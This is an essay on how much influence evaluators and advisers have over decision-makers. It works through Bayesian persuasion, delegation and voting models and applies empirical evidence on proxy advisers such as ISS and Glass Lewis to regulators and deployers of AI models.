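Imagine a regulator that thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and would block it if the chance were above 30%. That threshold makes sense if releasing a dangerous model is about 2.3 times as bad as blocking a safe one. An evaluator's test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is dangerous after an alarm is

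$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8 + 0.9\times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%,$$

so the regulator blocks it. If the test raises an alarm for 30% of safe models, the probability is 0.08/0.35, or about 23%, and the regulator does nothing. The test still catches just as many dangerous models. But because most models are safe, the extra false alarms greatly outnumber the true ones.

The evaluator's influence changes abruptly at a false alarm rate of about 21%. Below that rate, an alarm raises the probability of a ban from zero to one. Above it, an alarm has no effect on this decision, even though it more than doubles the regulator's estimate of the danger.

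The regulator doesn't see how often an evaluator raises false alarms, so it has to use its own estimate. An evaluator that wrongly flags only 10% of safe models, but is believed to flag about 30%, can't get anything blocked. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries that evaluators' ties to the AI safety movement could put their role in policy at risk. An official who thinks evaluators are too eager to find danger will discount their alarms, but should find their all-clears more convincing, because finding nothing despite that eagerness is good evidence of safety. Some White House officials suspect instead that existing safety groups are too close to the companies, which should make all-clears less credible and alarms more credible.

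Leicht also fears that if governments repeatedly receive worrying results and do nothing, they may come to regard both the results and their own inaction as normal. In the example, this would raise the regulator's threshold, so a finding that would once have led to a ban would no longer be enough.

The 10% starting estimate is itself doubtful, because there is no long record of dangerous AI models to base it on. If the regulator knows only that the chance of a model being dangerous is between 2% and 25%, an alarm from the more accurate test raises that range to between 14% and 73%. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a decision-maker in this position that must choose how much freedom to give a better-informed but biased agent. Since it can't calculate an average result, it chooses the rule that minimises its largest possible regret, meaning how much worse it does than if it had known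 the truth. A regulator that reasoned this way might react to an alarm quite differently from one with a firm estimate.

### Persuading someone who could check

A biased adviser can have great influence without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but can choose how to investigate. The judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions from one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works, because each incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty.

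An evaluator that wanted models blocked could influence the regulator in the same way, using a test that flags every dangerous model and a quarter of the safe ones. A flagged model would have a 31% chance of being dangerous, just enough for a ban. The regulator would block about a third of all models, compared with a tenth under a perfect test, even though all the evaluator's reports would be true.

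In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) study advice to someone who can also investigate. In one of their examples, a seller wants to sell a product whatever its quality. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller chooses a test whose result the buyer sees for free, and the buyer can then pay for more information. The price is $\lambda$ per unit of uncertainty that the buyer expects to remove. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is highest when good and bad are equally likely.

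If checking is impossible, the buyer buys once the product is at least 50% likely to be good. If checking is possible, a buyer who is only 50% sure will look further before paying. The buyer buys without checking only if the probability that the product is good is at least

$$\bar\mu = \frac{\exp(1/\lambda)}{1+\exp(1/\lambda)}.$$

The seller's best test passes every good product and just enough bad ones that a pass leaves the buyer's belief that the product is good at exactly $\bar\mu$. If that belief starts at 30%, the probability of a sale is $0.3/\bar\mu$.

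| Price of checking, $\lambda$ | Confidence the buyer needs | Probability of a sale | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is impossible | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 48% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 41% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 34% | 0.26 |

When checking is cheaper, the seller has less power to persuade and the buyer is better off, even though the buyer never checks. Matysková and Montes prove that the seller can always achieve its best result by giving enough information to make further checking pointless, since it can supply for free whatever the buyer would have looked for. At a price of 2, the buyer wouldn't have investigated even without the seller's test. The ability to check still matters, because the buyer would investigate if a weak test left it undecided.

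A lack of checking can mean two opposite things. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser gains control when the decision-maker doesn't know the answer. In Matysková and Montes's model, the decision-maker may leave the adviser's work unchecked because the adviser knew it could be checked and so produced convincing evidence. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the decision-maker could have found out and how hard that would have been, as well as how often it tried.

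In this model, making checking easier never helps the biased adviser. It also never hurts the decision-maker when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, provided that the adviser gains from persuasion. With more options, easier checking can hurt the decision-maker.

Consider a regulator that may need to tighten or loosen its rules, and can make a large change, a small change or none. It would make a large change if it knew the right direction. Its evaluator agrees about the direction but always prefers a small change, so it leaves the regulator just unsure enough to be cautious. With the payoffs that Matysková and Montes use for a dispute of this kind, the evaluator leaves the regulator 87.5% sure of the direction if checking is impossible. If checking costs 15, a regulator that was 87.5% sure would investigate and might then make a large change, so the evaluator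 leaves it only 84% sure. If checking costs just over 6, the evaluator leaves it 79% sure. Making checks somewhat cheaper therefore hurts the regulator. Below 6, the evaluator can no longer prevent large changes, so it reveals everything to make sure that the regulator at least gets the direction right, and the regulator benefits.

A cheap but crude test can also leave the buyer worse off. Matysková and Montes consider a buyer who can pay a fixed fee for a test that is right 80% of the time. Suppose again that the buyer starts with a 30% belief that the product is good. If the fee is 0.1, the seller provides enough evidence to make the buyer 70% sure before a purchase, and the buyer's expected gain is 0.17. If the test is almost free, the seller often provides weak evidence and lets the buyer run the test, because some bad products will pass by luck, and the buyer's expected gain falls to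 0.10. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020), in *Testing, disclosure and approval*, similarly find that applicants may disclose less if a certifier can't commit to how much it will test. A deployer that relies on a quick public benchmark could have the same problem if the seller knows which faults the benchmark misses.

These persuasion models assume that the adviser's information costs nothing to produce and that everyone understands how the adviser designed its tests. Neither assumption is quite true of AI evaluation. Good tests are expensive, so an evaluator can't always supply everything a regulator would have looked for. Readers also rarely know a test's error rates. If they can't tell a demanding test from an easy one, an evaluator has less reason to choose the demanding one, and being able to check protects a regulator less than the table shows.

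### What raises or lowers influence

Outside information usually reduces an adviser's influence because the decision-maker can use it to overrule the adviser or insist on stronger evidence. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not make proposals they expect to be rejected. If a regulator has never overruled an evaluator, the evaluator might be in control, or it might have learned which recommendations to avoid.

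More precise findings are more convincing, and they help the decision-maker as long as it keeps the final say. Handing over the decision is riskier, because a better-informed agent can then leave the decision-maker worse off. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) includes such cases. For example, suppose a regulator would block a model at a 30% chance of danger and its evaluator would block it at 10%. Both initially put the chance at 5%, so without a test the evaluator would release the model, as the regulator wants. If a weak test raised their estimate to 20%, the evaluator would block the model even though the regulator would still want it released. A regulator that kept the decision could use the same result and still release the model.

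A decision-maker has less desire to check an adviser who shares its interests, so that adviser has more influence. But perfect agreement isn't always best for the decision-maker. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), the adviser starts with no special knowledge and has to put effort into gathering information. An adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's may then gather more information than one who agrees completely, and the better-informed advice can be worth a slight slant. For this reason, an evaluator that worries more about AI than the regulator does may be useful, even if the regulator has to discount its recommendations a little.

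Rival advisers can weaken or strengthen each other's influence. In the earlier example, the regulator estimates a 47% chance that the model is dangerous after an alarm from the more accurate test. If a second evaluator with an equally accurate and independent test gives the model an all-clear, the estimate falls to about 16% and the regulator no longer blocks it. One alarm from the less accurate test leaves the estimate at 23%, too low for the regulator to block the model. A second, independent alarm from an equally weak test raises it to 44%, which is high enough. The second alarm adds much less if the evaluators use the same test data or make the same mistakes.

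Competition also affects what advisers reveal. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that competition tends to increase the information revealed when every adviser can run any test, including one whose results depend on its rivals' results. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that competition can reduce information unless the tests available to each adviser meet a certain condition. This limitation matters for AI evaluators because developers give some much more access than others.

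In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* compared one adviser with two who reported in turn, and found that the pair revealed more in total. With a single adviser, the adviser chose a noisy test and the other player acted on the result, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, adding advisers can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each may reveal less when others are also reporting.

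Influence also depends on how close the decision-maker already was to acting. If the regulator's initial estimate had been 25% instead of 10%, even the less accurate test's alarm would have raised it to 47% and led to a ban. If the initial estimate had been 2%, the more accurate test's alarm would have raised it only to 14%, which would not have led to a ban. An evaluator may therefore have the most influence on decisions about models that already worry people and the least when nobody expected the danger, even though its information could be worth the most in that case.

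Which test results can change a decision also depends on how the regulator weighs its two possible mistakes. A regulator that thought releasing a dangerous model was 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one would block any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. If its starting estimate were 10%, it would block every untested model, so an alarm could not change its decision. But an all-clear from the less accurate test would lower its estimate to 3%, and it could release the model. This regulator would release 65% of models because of that test, even though the same test could never lead the first regulator to block one.

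## Can reliance on one good adviser make decisions worse?

Honest advice can't hurt someone who decides alone and can ignore it, but it can hurt a group that votes. Pension funds and other large investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every proposal, so many of them buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), had over 1,900 institutional clients in 2019, and there is strong evidence that its recommendations affect votes. Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, found that even an unbiased adviser that is better informed than any of its clients can make a company's decisions worse.

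Suppose three shareholders with equal stakes vote on a merger. Each does its own research, which is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If all three follow an adviser that is right 75% of the time, the vote is right only 75% of the time. Each shareholder is better informed than before, but when the adviser is wrong, all three vote the wrong way. The gap widens with more voters. With five shareholders, the vote would be right 84% of the time if they each did their own research, but still only 75% if they all followed the adviser.

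A little reliance on the adviser helps. If only one of the three shareholders switches to it, the vote is right 80.5% of the time. Accuracy falls when a second shareholder switches, because the two followers always vote the same way and decide the result.

These figures compare outcomes but don't describe a full equilibrium. If two shareholders always followed the adviser, the third shareholder's vote would never matter, so that shareholder wouldn't pay for research or advice. Predicting what shareholders would do requires knowing the cost of research and the price of advice.

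### How each shareholder chooses

In Malenko and Malenko's model, an odd number of shareholders, $N$, vote on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the value of each share by 1. The adviser's signal is right with probability $\pi$, and a shareholder's own research is right with probability $p$. The adviser first sets a fee, $f$. Each shareholder then decides whether to buy the adviser's signal, do its own research at a cost of $c$, do both or do neither. Shareholders vote after seeing any information they paid for, and the majority decides.

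In equilibrium, no shareholder pays for both signals, because if the two disagreed, the shareholder would have to ignore one and would have wasted the money spent on it. Shareholders who pay for neither vote at random.

A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Suppose all the other shareholders are either following the adviser or voting at random. A tie then reveals nothing about whether the adviser is right, so the two signals are worth

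$$\text{own research: } P(\text{tie})\,(p-\tfrac12) \qquad\qquad \text{advice: } P(\text{tie})\,(\pi-\tfrac12).$$

If they cost the same, the shareholder picks the more precise one, even if the difference is tiny and many others already follow the adviser.

This choice is sensible for each shareholder, but it can leave the group stuck with worse decisions. When all three shareholders in the example follow the adviser, one shareholder can't change the outcome by returning to its own research, because the other two still decide the vote. Two of them would have to switch together. Free-riding adds to the problem because each shareholder gets only part of the benefit of its research. It may therefore buy cheaper advice even when research would add more to the value of the company. A sole owner would get the whole benefit and would choose correctly.

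The model's weakest assumption is that shareholders pay for information because their vote might break a tie. *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) looked at 489,657 corporate votes between 2003 and 2018. The margin was below 5% in only 2.7% of them, and the typical margin was 67%. Many funds probably buy advice for other reasons, such as their legal duty to vote in their clients' interests. Shared mistakes would still be a danger, but the model's predictions about who buys what, and at what price, are less reliable.

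### What the fee does

*Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), an earlier draft by Malenko and Malenko, includes an example with 35 shareholders. Each can do research that is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of what a good proposal would add to the value of their stake. Without an adviser, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research, and the vote is right about 79% of the time. If an adviser that is right 75% of the time enters the market, the model gives the following results, with the fee shown as a percentage of the same potential gain.

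| Adviser's fee | Shareholders doing research | Shareholders buying advice | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% or more | 45% | 0% | 79% |
| 2.0% | 39% | 3% | 78% |
| 1.7% | 33% | 6% | 77% |
| 1.6% | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26% | 72% |
| Almost free | 0% | Nearly all | 75% |

As the fee falls from 2.5% to 1.7%, advice replaces some of the research and the vote becomes slightly less accurate. At about 1.6%, all research stops and the vote becomes much less accurate. Further fee cuts help, because shareholders who would have voted at random now follow the adviser. But even free advice leaves the vote less accurate than it was without an adviser, and would improve it only if the adviser were right more than 79% of the time.

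The adviser sets its fee to maximise its profit. In this example it charges the highest fee at which nobody does research, about 1.6%, so its clients get the worst result in the table. Once the adviser is right more than 84% of the time, competition from research no longer limits its fee. The adviser improves the vote only if it is right more than 92% of the time.

Even an adviser that was always right would sell too little of its advice. If all 35 shareholders followed it, they would never make a mistake, but the adviser earns the most by selling to only about six of them (a fraction $1/\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ shareholders). The others vote at random, so the vote is right only 84% of the time. The adviser doesn't want more customers because they would tend to vote the same way, which makes a tie less likely and the advice less valuable to each of them. To sell to twice as many, it would have to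 cut its fee from about 4.1% to 0.9%, and its revenue would fall by more than half.

If research cost half as much, shareholders would do enough of it to be right about 93% of the time without an adviser. Even an adviser that was never wrong could not improve on that if it charged its most profitable fee.

### Why cheaper or more open advice can hurt

ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, had 97% of the market when Malenko and Malenko wrote their draft, and many people wanted more competition to bring down prices. In the model, a small price cut helps if shareholders have already stopped doing their own research, because it replaces random votes with informed ones. It hurts if some shareholders still do research, because more of them will stop. A regulator would need to know whether shareholders were still doing research before it pushed fees down.

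Disclosing an adviser's quality can also make decisions worse. In the draft's example, an adviser is right 70% of the time on half of all proposals, perhaps because it has no conflict of interest there, and 50% of the time on the rest. If shareholders can't tell the two kinds of proposal apart, they treat the adviser as right 60% of the time and rarely buy its advice, and the vote is right about 78% of the time.

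If the adviser has to disclose its precision on each proposal, shareholders ignore its advice on the proposals where it is worthless, and get those votes right 79% of the time. But they stop doing research on the other proposals and get only 67% of those votes right, so the average falls to 73%. Disclosure helps if the better advice is good enough to improve the vote, or if shareholders would otherwise have done no research.

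AI evaluators could face the same problem if they published their error rates. A buyer who would have kept checking might stop after learning that an evaluator was fairly good. This is a poor argument for secrecy, though, because buyers also need error rates to recognise a worthless evaluator.

### Why a seller of research gains from close votes

Proxy advisers sell research reports to subscribers, but their recommendations often become public through the press. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) models an adviser that knows which proposals are good, doesn't care how the vote turns out and wants only to sell reports. In the model, the reports are accurate because subscribers would pay less for worse ones. The free recommendations are less reliable because the adviser can use them to increase demand for the reports.

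Imagine 100 proposals, of which shareholders expect 80 to be good. Without a recommendation, nearly everyone would vote in favour, so no result would be close and nobody would need a report. The adviser can change this by recommending against all 20 bad proposals and 20 of the good ones. Shareholders who see a negative recommendation but not the report now think the proposal is as likely to be good as bad. Their votes split, so any one shareholder's vote might decide the result, which makes the report worth buying.

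With 25 shareholders and very few subscribers, this is close to the adviser's best policy. If 10% of shareholders subscribe, the adviser does best to oppose even more proposals, about 53, including 33 good ones. The method resembles that of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, except that the adviser wants close votes rather than convictions.

General rules give an adviser a respectable way to do this. ISS's guidelines recommend voting against directors who sit on more than five boards. A subscriber can read in the report that a particular director has long experience and undemanding posts elsewhere, but someone who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether there are other objections to the director. Critics often take a fund's vote with management against an adviser's recommendation as a sign of weak oversight, but Malenko and colleagues conclude that the fund may simply have read the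 report.

Some evidence fits the theory. Malenko and colleagues cite an estimate by Blonien and colleagues (2024) that ISS makes very few errors when it supports management and more when it opposes it. But an adviser with no interest in controversy could produce the same pattern. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are good, and an honest adviser judges 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones correctly. It will oppose 18 bad proposals and 8 good ones, so about 31% of its negative recommendations will be wrong, compared with 3% of its positive ones. Nadya Malenko acknowledged in University of Michigan's *Proxy advisers have inherent incentive to create controversy, study shows* (2022) that the theory can't show whether this incentive drives actual recommendations.

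She also suggested that regulators might stop advisers from publishing recommendations, though she didn't think this was necessarily the best solution. Malenko and colleagues find that a ban could make votes worse. Even a slanted recommendation contains some information, and without it small shareholders would mostly vote with management.

### Advice for the average client

So far all shareholders have wanted the same thing. Câmara and colleagues allow them to disagree about how much weight, $\theta$, a company should give to social goals such as lower emissions, with the rest of the weight going to profit. Funds also differ in how much they care about their voting record, $\lambda$. Some funds advertise their votes to attract socially minded investors, while a small index fund may hardly care. An adviser that has no competitors and can charge each fund what it is willing to pay does best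 to give social goals a weight of

$$\alpha^* = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\lambda,\theta)}{E[\lambda]},$$

which is the average of its clients' preferences, weighted by how much they care.

Suppose three funds of equal size want weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.4. If the third fund cares four times as much about its record as each of the others does, the adviser chooses 0.65. A majority would prefer a weight of about 0.2, but all three funds follow the advice because it is still better than voting blindly. This slant can arise even if the adviser has no ideology or conflict of interest. The advice can distort votes even if it doesn't lead any fund to do less research, because uninformed funds that follow it may outvote funds that studied the proposal themselves.

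Competition between advisers doesn't always fix this. Two advisers will offer different slants because they can't charge much for identical advice. Both may be further from the majority's view than a single adviser's compromise would be. With enough advisers, every fund can buy advice that suits it. A few firms can provide the same variety by customising their advice, though at prices at least as high.

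According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, Glass Lewis plans to move in this direction by ending its single set of standard recommendations in 2027, and most of its clients already use custom or thematic policies. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Moving (Gradually) to Bespoke Policies Rather Than Benchmark* adds that the firm will eventually offer four perspectives, while ISS has no plans to drop its standard recommendations. Tailoring should reduce the slant, but if all four perspectives use the same research, a mistake in it, such as an error about a company's accounts, would still affect every client.

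An AI evaluator that combines several tests into one score also has to choose how much each test counts. A bank may care most about whether a model leaks customer data, while a games studio may care most about whether it refuses harmless requests. If banks pay more for the score, the evaluator has a reason to choose weights that suit them. But the studio can still buy a different model from the one the banks prefer, whereas a shareholder is bound by the majority's decision.

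### What changes when deployers decide separately

Each deployer chooses its own AI model rather than voting with others. If its own checks are right 70% of the time and an evaluator is right 75% of the time, a deployer that replaces its checks with the evaluator's findings will make better decisions and save money. Malenko and Malenko's result therefore doesn't apply to deployers in general. It could apply to a company board or a standards committee that votes on AI, if its members would otherwise have investigated separately.

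Shared mistakes can still cause trouble, even when the evaluator is more accurate than each deployer. Suppose 100 deployers must each decide whether the same model is fit for use. If they check it independently, about 30 of them will be wrong, and the chance that more than half are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. If they all follow one evaluator, the average number of mistakes falls to 25, but there is a 25% chance that all 100 are wrong.

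If every mistake does the same harm however many deployers make it, the evaluator is the better choice. But some failures are much worse when they happen everywhere. If one hospital's AI scheduling system fails, other hospitals can take its patients unless their own systems have failed too. Suppose a failure at all 100 deployers causes an extra loss equal to $K$ ordinary mistakes. The expected loss is then $25 + 0.25K$ with the evaluator and 30 when deployers check for themselves, so relying on the evaluator is worse if $K$ is more than 20.

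An insurer that covered all 100 deployers would hardly ever face more than 45 claims at once if their checks were independent. If the deployers shared an evaluator, the insurer would face fewer claims on average, but it would need enough money to pay all 100 at once.

Reliance on one evaluator also makes its mistakes harder to discover. If a model is unfit and 100 deployers test it separately, about 70 of them will find out and can warn the rest. A regulator that collected all their results and followed the majority would almost never be wrong. If the deployers all rely on an evaluator that missed the fault, nobody will know until something goes wrong. Each deployer has little reason to pay for an extra check because it can free-ride on the others.

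These figures assume that deployers' own checks fail independently, which may be far from true. If all 100 ran the same public benchmark and it was right 70% of the time, they would already be wrong together 30% of the time. Switching to the evaluator would reduce that to 25%.

Some deployers will also keep running their own checks. Suppose a model is 50% likely to be fit for use, and a hospital will deploy it only if it is at least 80% sure. The evaluator's approval makes the hospital 75% sure, so it runs its own check. If the model passes, the hospital becomes 87.5% sure and deploys it. A company that needs to be only 50% sure has no use for a second check, because it would still be 56% sure after a bad result. An evaluator is therefore most likely to replace checks by deployers with little to lose from deploying an unfit model, though a precise enough evaluator would replace cautious deployers'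 checks too.

The incentive to create controversy takes a different form when there is no vote. Malenko and colleagues find that an adviser with only one client does best by giving away no information and putting it all in the paid report. Deployers that decide separately are each like that client, so an evaluator that publishes a free score and sells the details would gain from making the score too vague to act on. Nonprofits that publish their full findings for free don't have this incentive.

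### When there was no research to crowd out

An adviser can't crowd out research that nobody would have done. In the example with 35 shareholders, nobody would do research if it cost more than about 2% of the potential gain, and any adviser more accurate than a coin toss would then improve the vote. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* uses this reasoning to predict that advisers will lower a company's value if its shareholders would otherwise do research, and may raise it if each shareholder's stake is too small to make research worthwhile.

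An adviser's effect also depends on when shareholders see its recommendation. In Malenko and Malenko's model, they decide whether to do research before they see it. *When Do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions* (Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner, 2026) lets them see it first, and also assumes that the board knows at least as much as any one shareholder. In that model, shareholders who couldn't wait for the recommendation would do best to approve whatever the board proposed and do no research. Deployers can usually wait for an evaluator's report and then run their own tests only on models about which it raises doubts.

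An evaluator that tests a leading model for deception or sabotage probably replaces very little of deployers' own research, because few of them could run such tests. Suppose only 20 of the 100 deployers would have checked the model and the other 80 would have guessed. About 54 of the 100 would have been right, compared with an average of 75 if they all follow the evaluator. The risk of a shared mistake may also exist without the evaluator. If the 80 would simply have bought the most popular model, they would all have been wrong whenever that model was unfit.

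Deployers know much more about their own work, so relying on an evaluator there can make their decisions worse. Suppose an insurer could test its AI agent on past claims and judge with 70% accuracy whether the agent handles them properly. If the insurer skips the test because the underlying model has a good general evaluation, its accuracy on that question falls to 50%, even if the evaluator was right about everything it tested.

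## How far do shareholders and voters follow their advisers?

American shareholders vote on what their companies pay top executives. In 2,020 of these votes in 2010 and 2011, the average pay plan won 93% support when ISS recommended approving it and 69% when ISS recommended rejecting it. The gap doesn't prove that shareholders followed ISS, because both could have independently disliked a bad plan. ISS made this argument in 2012, when regulators were worried about its power, saying that many investors simply shared its principles.

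### Separating the advice from the facts

*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) used ISS's screening rule to tell the two explanations apart. ISS compared each company's one-year and three-year total shareholder returns with its industry's medians. If a company was below both medians, ISS examined its pay plan in depth. Otherwise ISS was likely to recommend approval without much analysis. Companies just below the cutoff should be almost the same as those just above it, so a sudden difference in how their shareholders vote probably comes from ISS's advice.

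Just below the cutoff, the chance of a negative recommendation was about 20 percentage points higher and support for the pay plan was about 5 points lower. If the extra negative recommendations caused the whole fall in support, each one cost

$$\frac{5}{0.20} = 25 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A more formal analysis of the 403 votes closest to the cutoff gives almost the same answer.

Malenko and Shen found no such jump in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, or in votes on directors, where the rule never applied. Companies could hardly have controlled which side of the cutoff they fell on, because it depended on the share prices of other companies in their industry. But the sample was only 403 votes, so the true effect could be well above or below 25 points. Earlier estimates ranged from about 6 to 25 points.

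The effect of the advice was about as large as the raw gap in support. This is surprising because the raw gap should have been larger if shareholders who did their own research had objected to the same plans as ISS. Malenko and Shen infer that ISS's objections may have had little to do with what these shareholders found, perhaps because large investors studied each company while ISS applied general rules. This undermines ISS's explanation of 2012, but it doesn't show whose objections were better.

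Shareholders rejected 29 of the 256 plans that ISS opposed and none of the 1,764 it supported. Even if ISS caused every defeat, its advice changed the probability of rejection by only about 11 percentage points. But these votes are advisory, and boards often respond to a result well short of defeat. Malenko and Shen cite Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013), who found that more than 70% of American companies changed their pay policies after at least 30% of votes went against them. When ISS opposed a plan, the average vote against it was 31%.

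*Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) found that a substantial number of companies changed their pay programmes before the shareholder vote. A company that makes the changes ISS favours may then win easily, so the vote count doesn't reflect ISS's influence.

Another way to hold the facts constant is to compare an adviser's clients with other investors voting on the same proposal. *The proxy advisory industry* (Shu) identifies each mutual fund's adviser from the format of the fund's regulatory filings. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to do the same. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Some of the difference may arise because funds choose an adviser they already agree with.

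Convenience seems to matter too. Among funds that bought advice from both firms, those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those that voted through Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Shu also found that advisers tend to change their recommendations after many investors disagree with them, so investors influence advisers as well.

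A third comparison gives a much larger estimate. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) cites a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022) in which support was 50.7 points lower among institutions, and 1.8 points lower among individual shareholders, when ISS opposed a proposal. Lux and colleagues treat the individuals as a control group because few of them see ISS's advice. But they are a poor control group, because someone with a few shares may not have studied the proposal at all, and so wouldn't react to its faults whether or not ISS pointed them out.

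### Funds that vote automatically

Some funds submit their ballots exactly as their adviser filled them in, which critics call robo-voting. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (Matsusaka and Shu, CLS Blue Sky Blog) examined over 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021. It counted a fund family as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes matched the recommendations of ISS, Glass Lewis or the company's management. In 2021, 22% of families matched ISS, 4% matched Glass Lewis and 6% matched management, about a third in total. *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence* (Shu, 2020) found that the share of ISS's customers who followed it blindly rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017.

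A fund can match ISS on 99% of votes, and so count as a robo-voter, while opposing it on one in five disputed items, because nearly everyone agrees on about 95% of ballot items, such as reappointing the auditor. A stricter test gives a similar result, though. Lux and colleagues cite a count by Paul Rose of 114 institutions, managing $5 trillion, that matched ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. By the same reasoning, these institutions must have followed the adviser on at least nine in ten disputed items.

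Matsusaka and Shu nevertheless think robo-voting rarely decides an election. Robo-voters tend to be small and cast only about 2% of votes, and the winning margin was smaller than their share in fewer than 2% of elections. These figures leave out pension funds, which Matsusaka and Shu suspect robo-vote a lot, and funds that study a few issues and leave the rest to their adviser. Since 2% of votes can't account for a 25-point effect, most of ISS's influence must come from investors like these, who follow its advice but aren't counted as robo-voters.

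Automatic voting can also be a deliberate choice. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) used data from Glass Lewis and found that about 80% of funds had given the firm their own voting rules to apply. The resulting custom recommendations differed from the firm's standard ones on more than 20% of ballots. For example, a fund that always supports climate proposals can set that rule once and then vote automatically at thousands of companies.

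This makes voting records hard to interpret. Researchers have often treated a vote against the standard recommendation as a sign that the fund did its own research. Hu and colleagues could see whether a person or the system had submitted each ballot. Funds with custom rules often departed from the standard recommendation on ballots the system had submitted, in some cases up to half the time on environmental, social and governance proposals. Those votes followed the fund's general view of the issue, without a review of the particular company.

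### Who does their own research

In the same data, funds were more likely to vote by hand when a meeting included a major decision, such as a contest for board seats, or when an adviser opposed management. Funds with custom rules concentrated their manual votes on contentious meetings more than other funds did. Advice can therefore reduce research on routine matters and free up time for research on important ones. This complicates the theory that a common adviser leaves a group of voters less well informed.

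Even the largest investors research only some of the companies they own. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2019) used records of who opened companies' filings on the regulator's website. The five largest fund families opened the documents for shareholder meetings at 29% of the companies they owned, mostly large ones, and index funds did less research. The 29% is only a rough guide, because investors can open a document without reading it or get the information elsewhere. But the research does seem to affect votes. According to Drexel LeBow's *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance*, funds that had looked up a company were more likely to vote against ISS's recommendation, and more likely to vote against management.

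Large investors disagree with ISS most visibly on shareholder proposals. ISS backed more than 70% of these in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the largest asset managers backed between 14% and 33%. Spatt argues in *Proxy Advisory Firms, Governance, Failure, and Regulation* that the managers' votes are the better standard because they spend heavily on studying how companies are run. ISS's greater support for these proposals also fits the theory that an adviser gains from stirring up controversy. But large managers may also want to stay on good terms with companies that could give them business, so their support for management isn't proof of better judgement.

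Investors with small stakes rely more on advisers. Malenko and Shen found that ISS influenced more votes at companies where institutions held many small or short-term stakes, and fewer where ownership was concentrated. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, since a small shareholder gains little from checking the advice.

### Whether the advice makes companies better

The evidence on company value is mixed. *Proxy Advisory Firms: Empirical Evidence and the Case for Reform* (Copland, Larcker and Tayan, 2018) reviews the research and concludes that advisers' influence on pay generally harms shareholders, but that their advice in contests for control of the board benefits them. Larcker co-wrote some of the research on pay, so the review isn't a fully independent check on that work.

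A likely reason for the difference is that advisers put more work into one kind of advice than the other. Spatt says that they apply general rules to recurring proposals but study each contest individually. This suggests that advice is best where clients would find it hardest to apply a rule of their own. One exception is ISS's support for the merger that Hewlett-Packard and Compaq announced in 2001. Hewlett-Packard's share price fell whenever the merger looked more likely, and the vote was close enough that ISS may have decided it.

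Copland and colleagues also complained that neither ISS nor Glass Lewis had disclosed any test of whether following its guidelines improved company performance. ISS does survey investors about what they want, but those surveys can't show whether its guidelines have that effect.

Counting errors hasn't settled how accurate the advisers are, either. A business-friendly think tank, the American Council for Capital Formation, found 107 filings from 2016 to 2018 in which companies challenged an adviser's work, alleging 39 factual errors and 51 analytical ones. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents the advisers' customers, replied that most of the alleged errors were really disagreements about method. Russell 3000 companies had about 28,000 ballot items in 2017 alone, so 90 alleged errors in three years is very few. But companies complain only when an error hurts them, so the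 count would leave out undeserved endorsements.

### The case against advisers and the case for them

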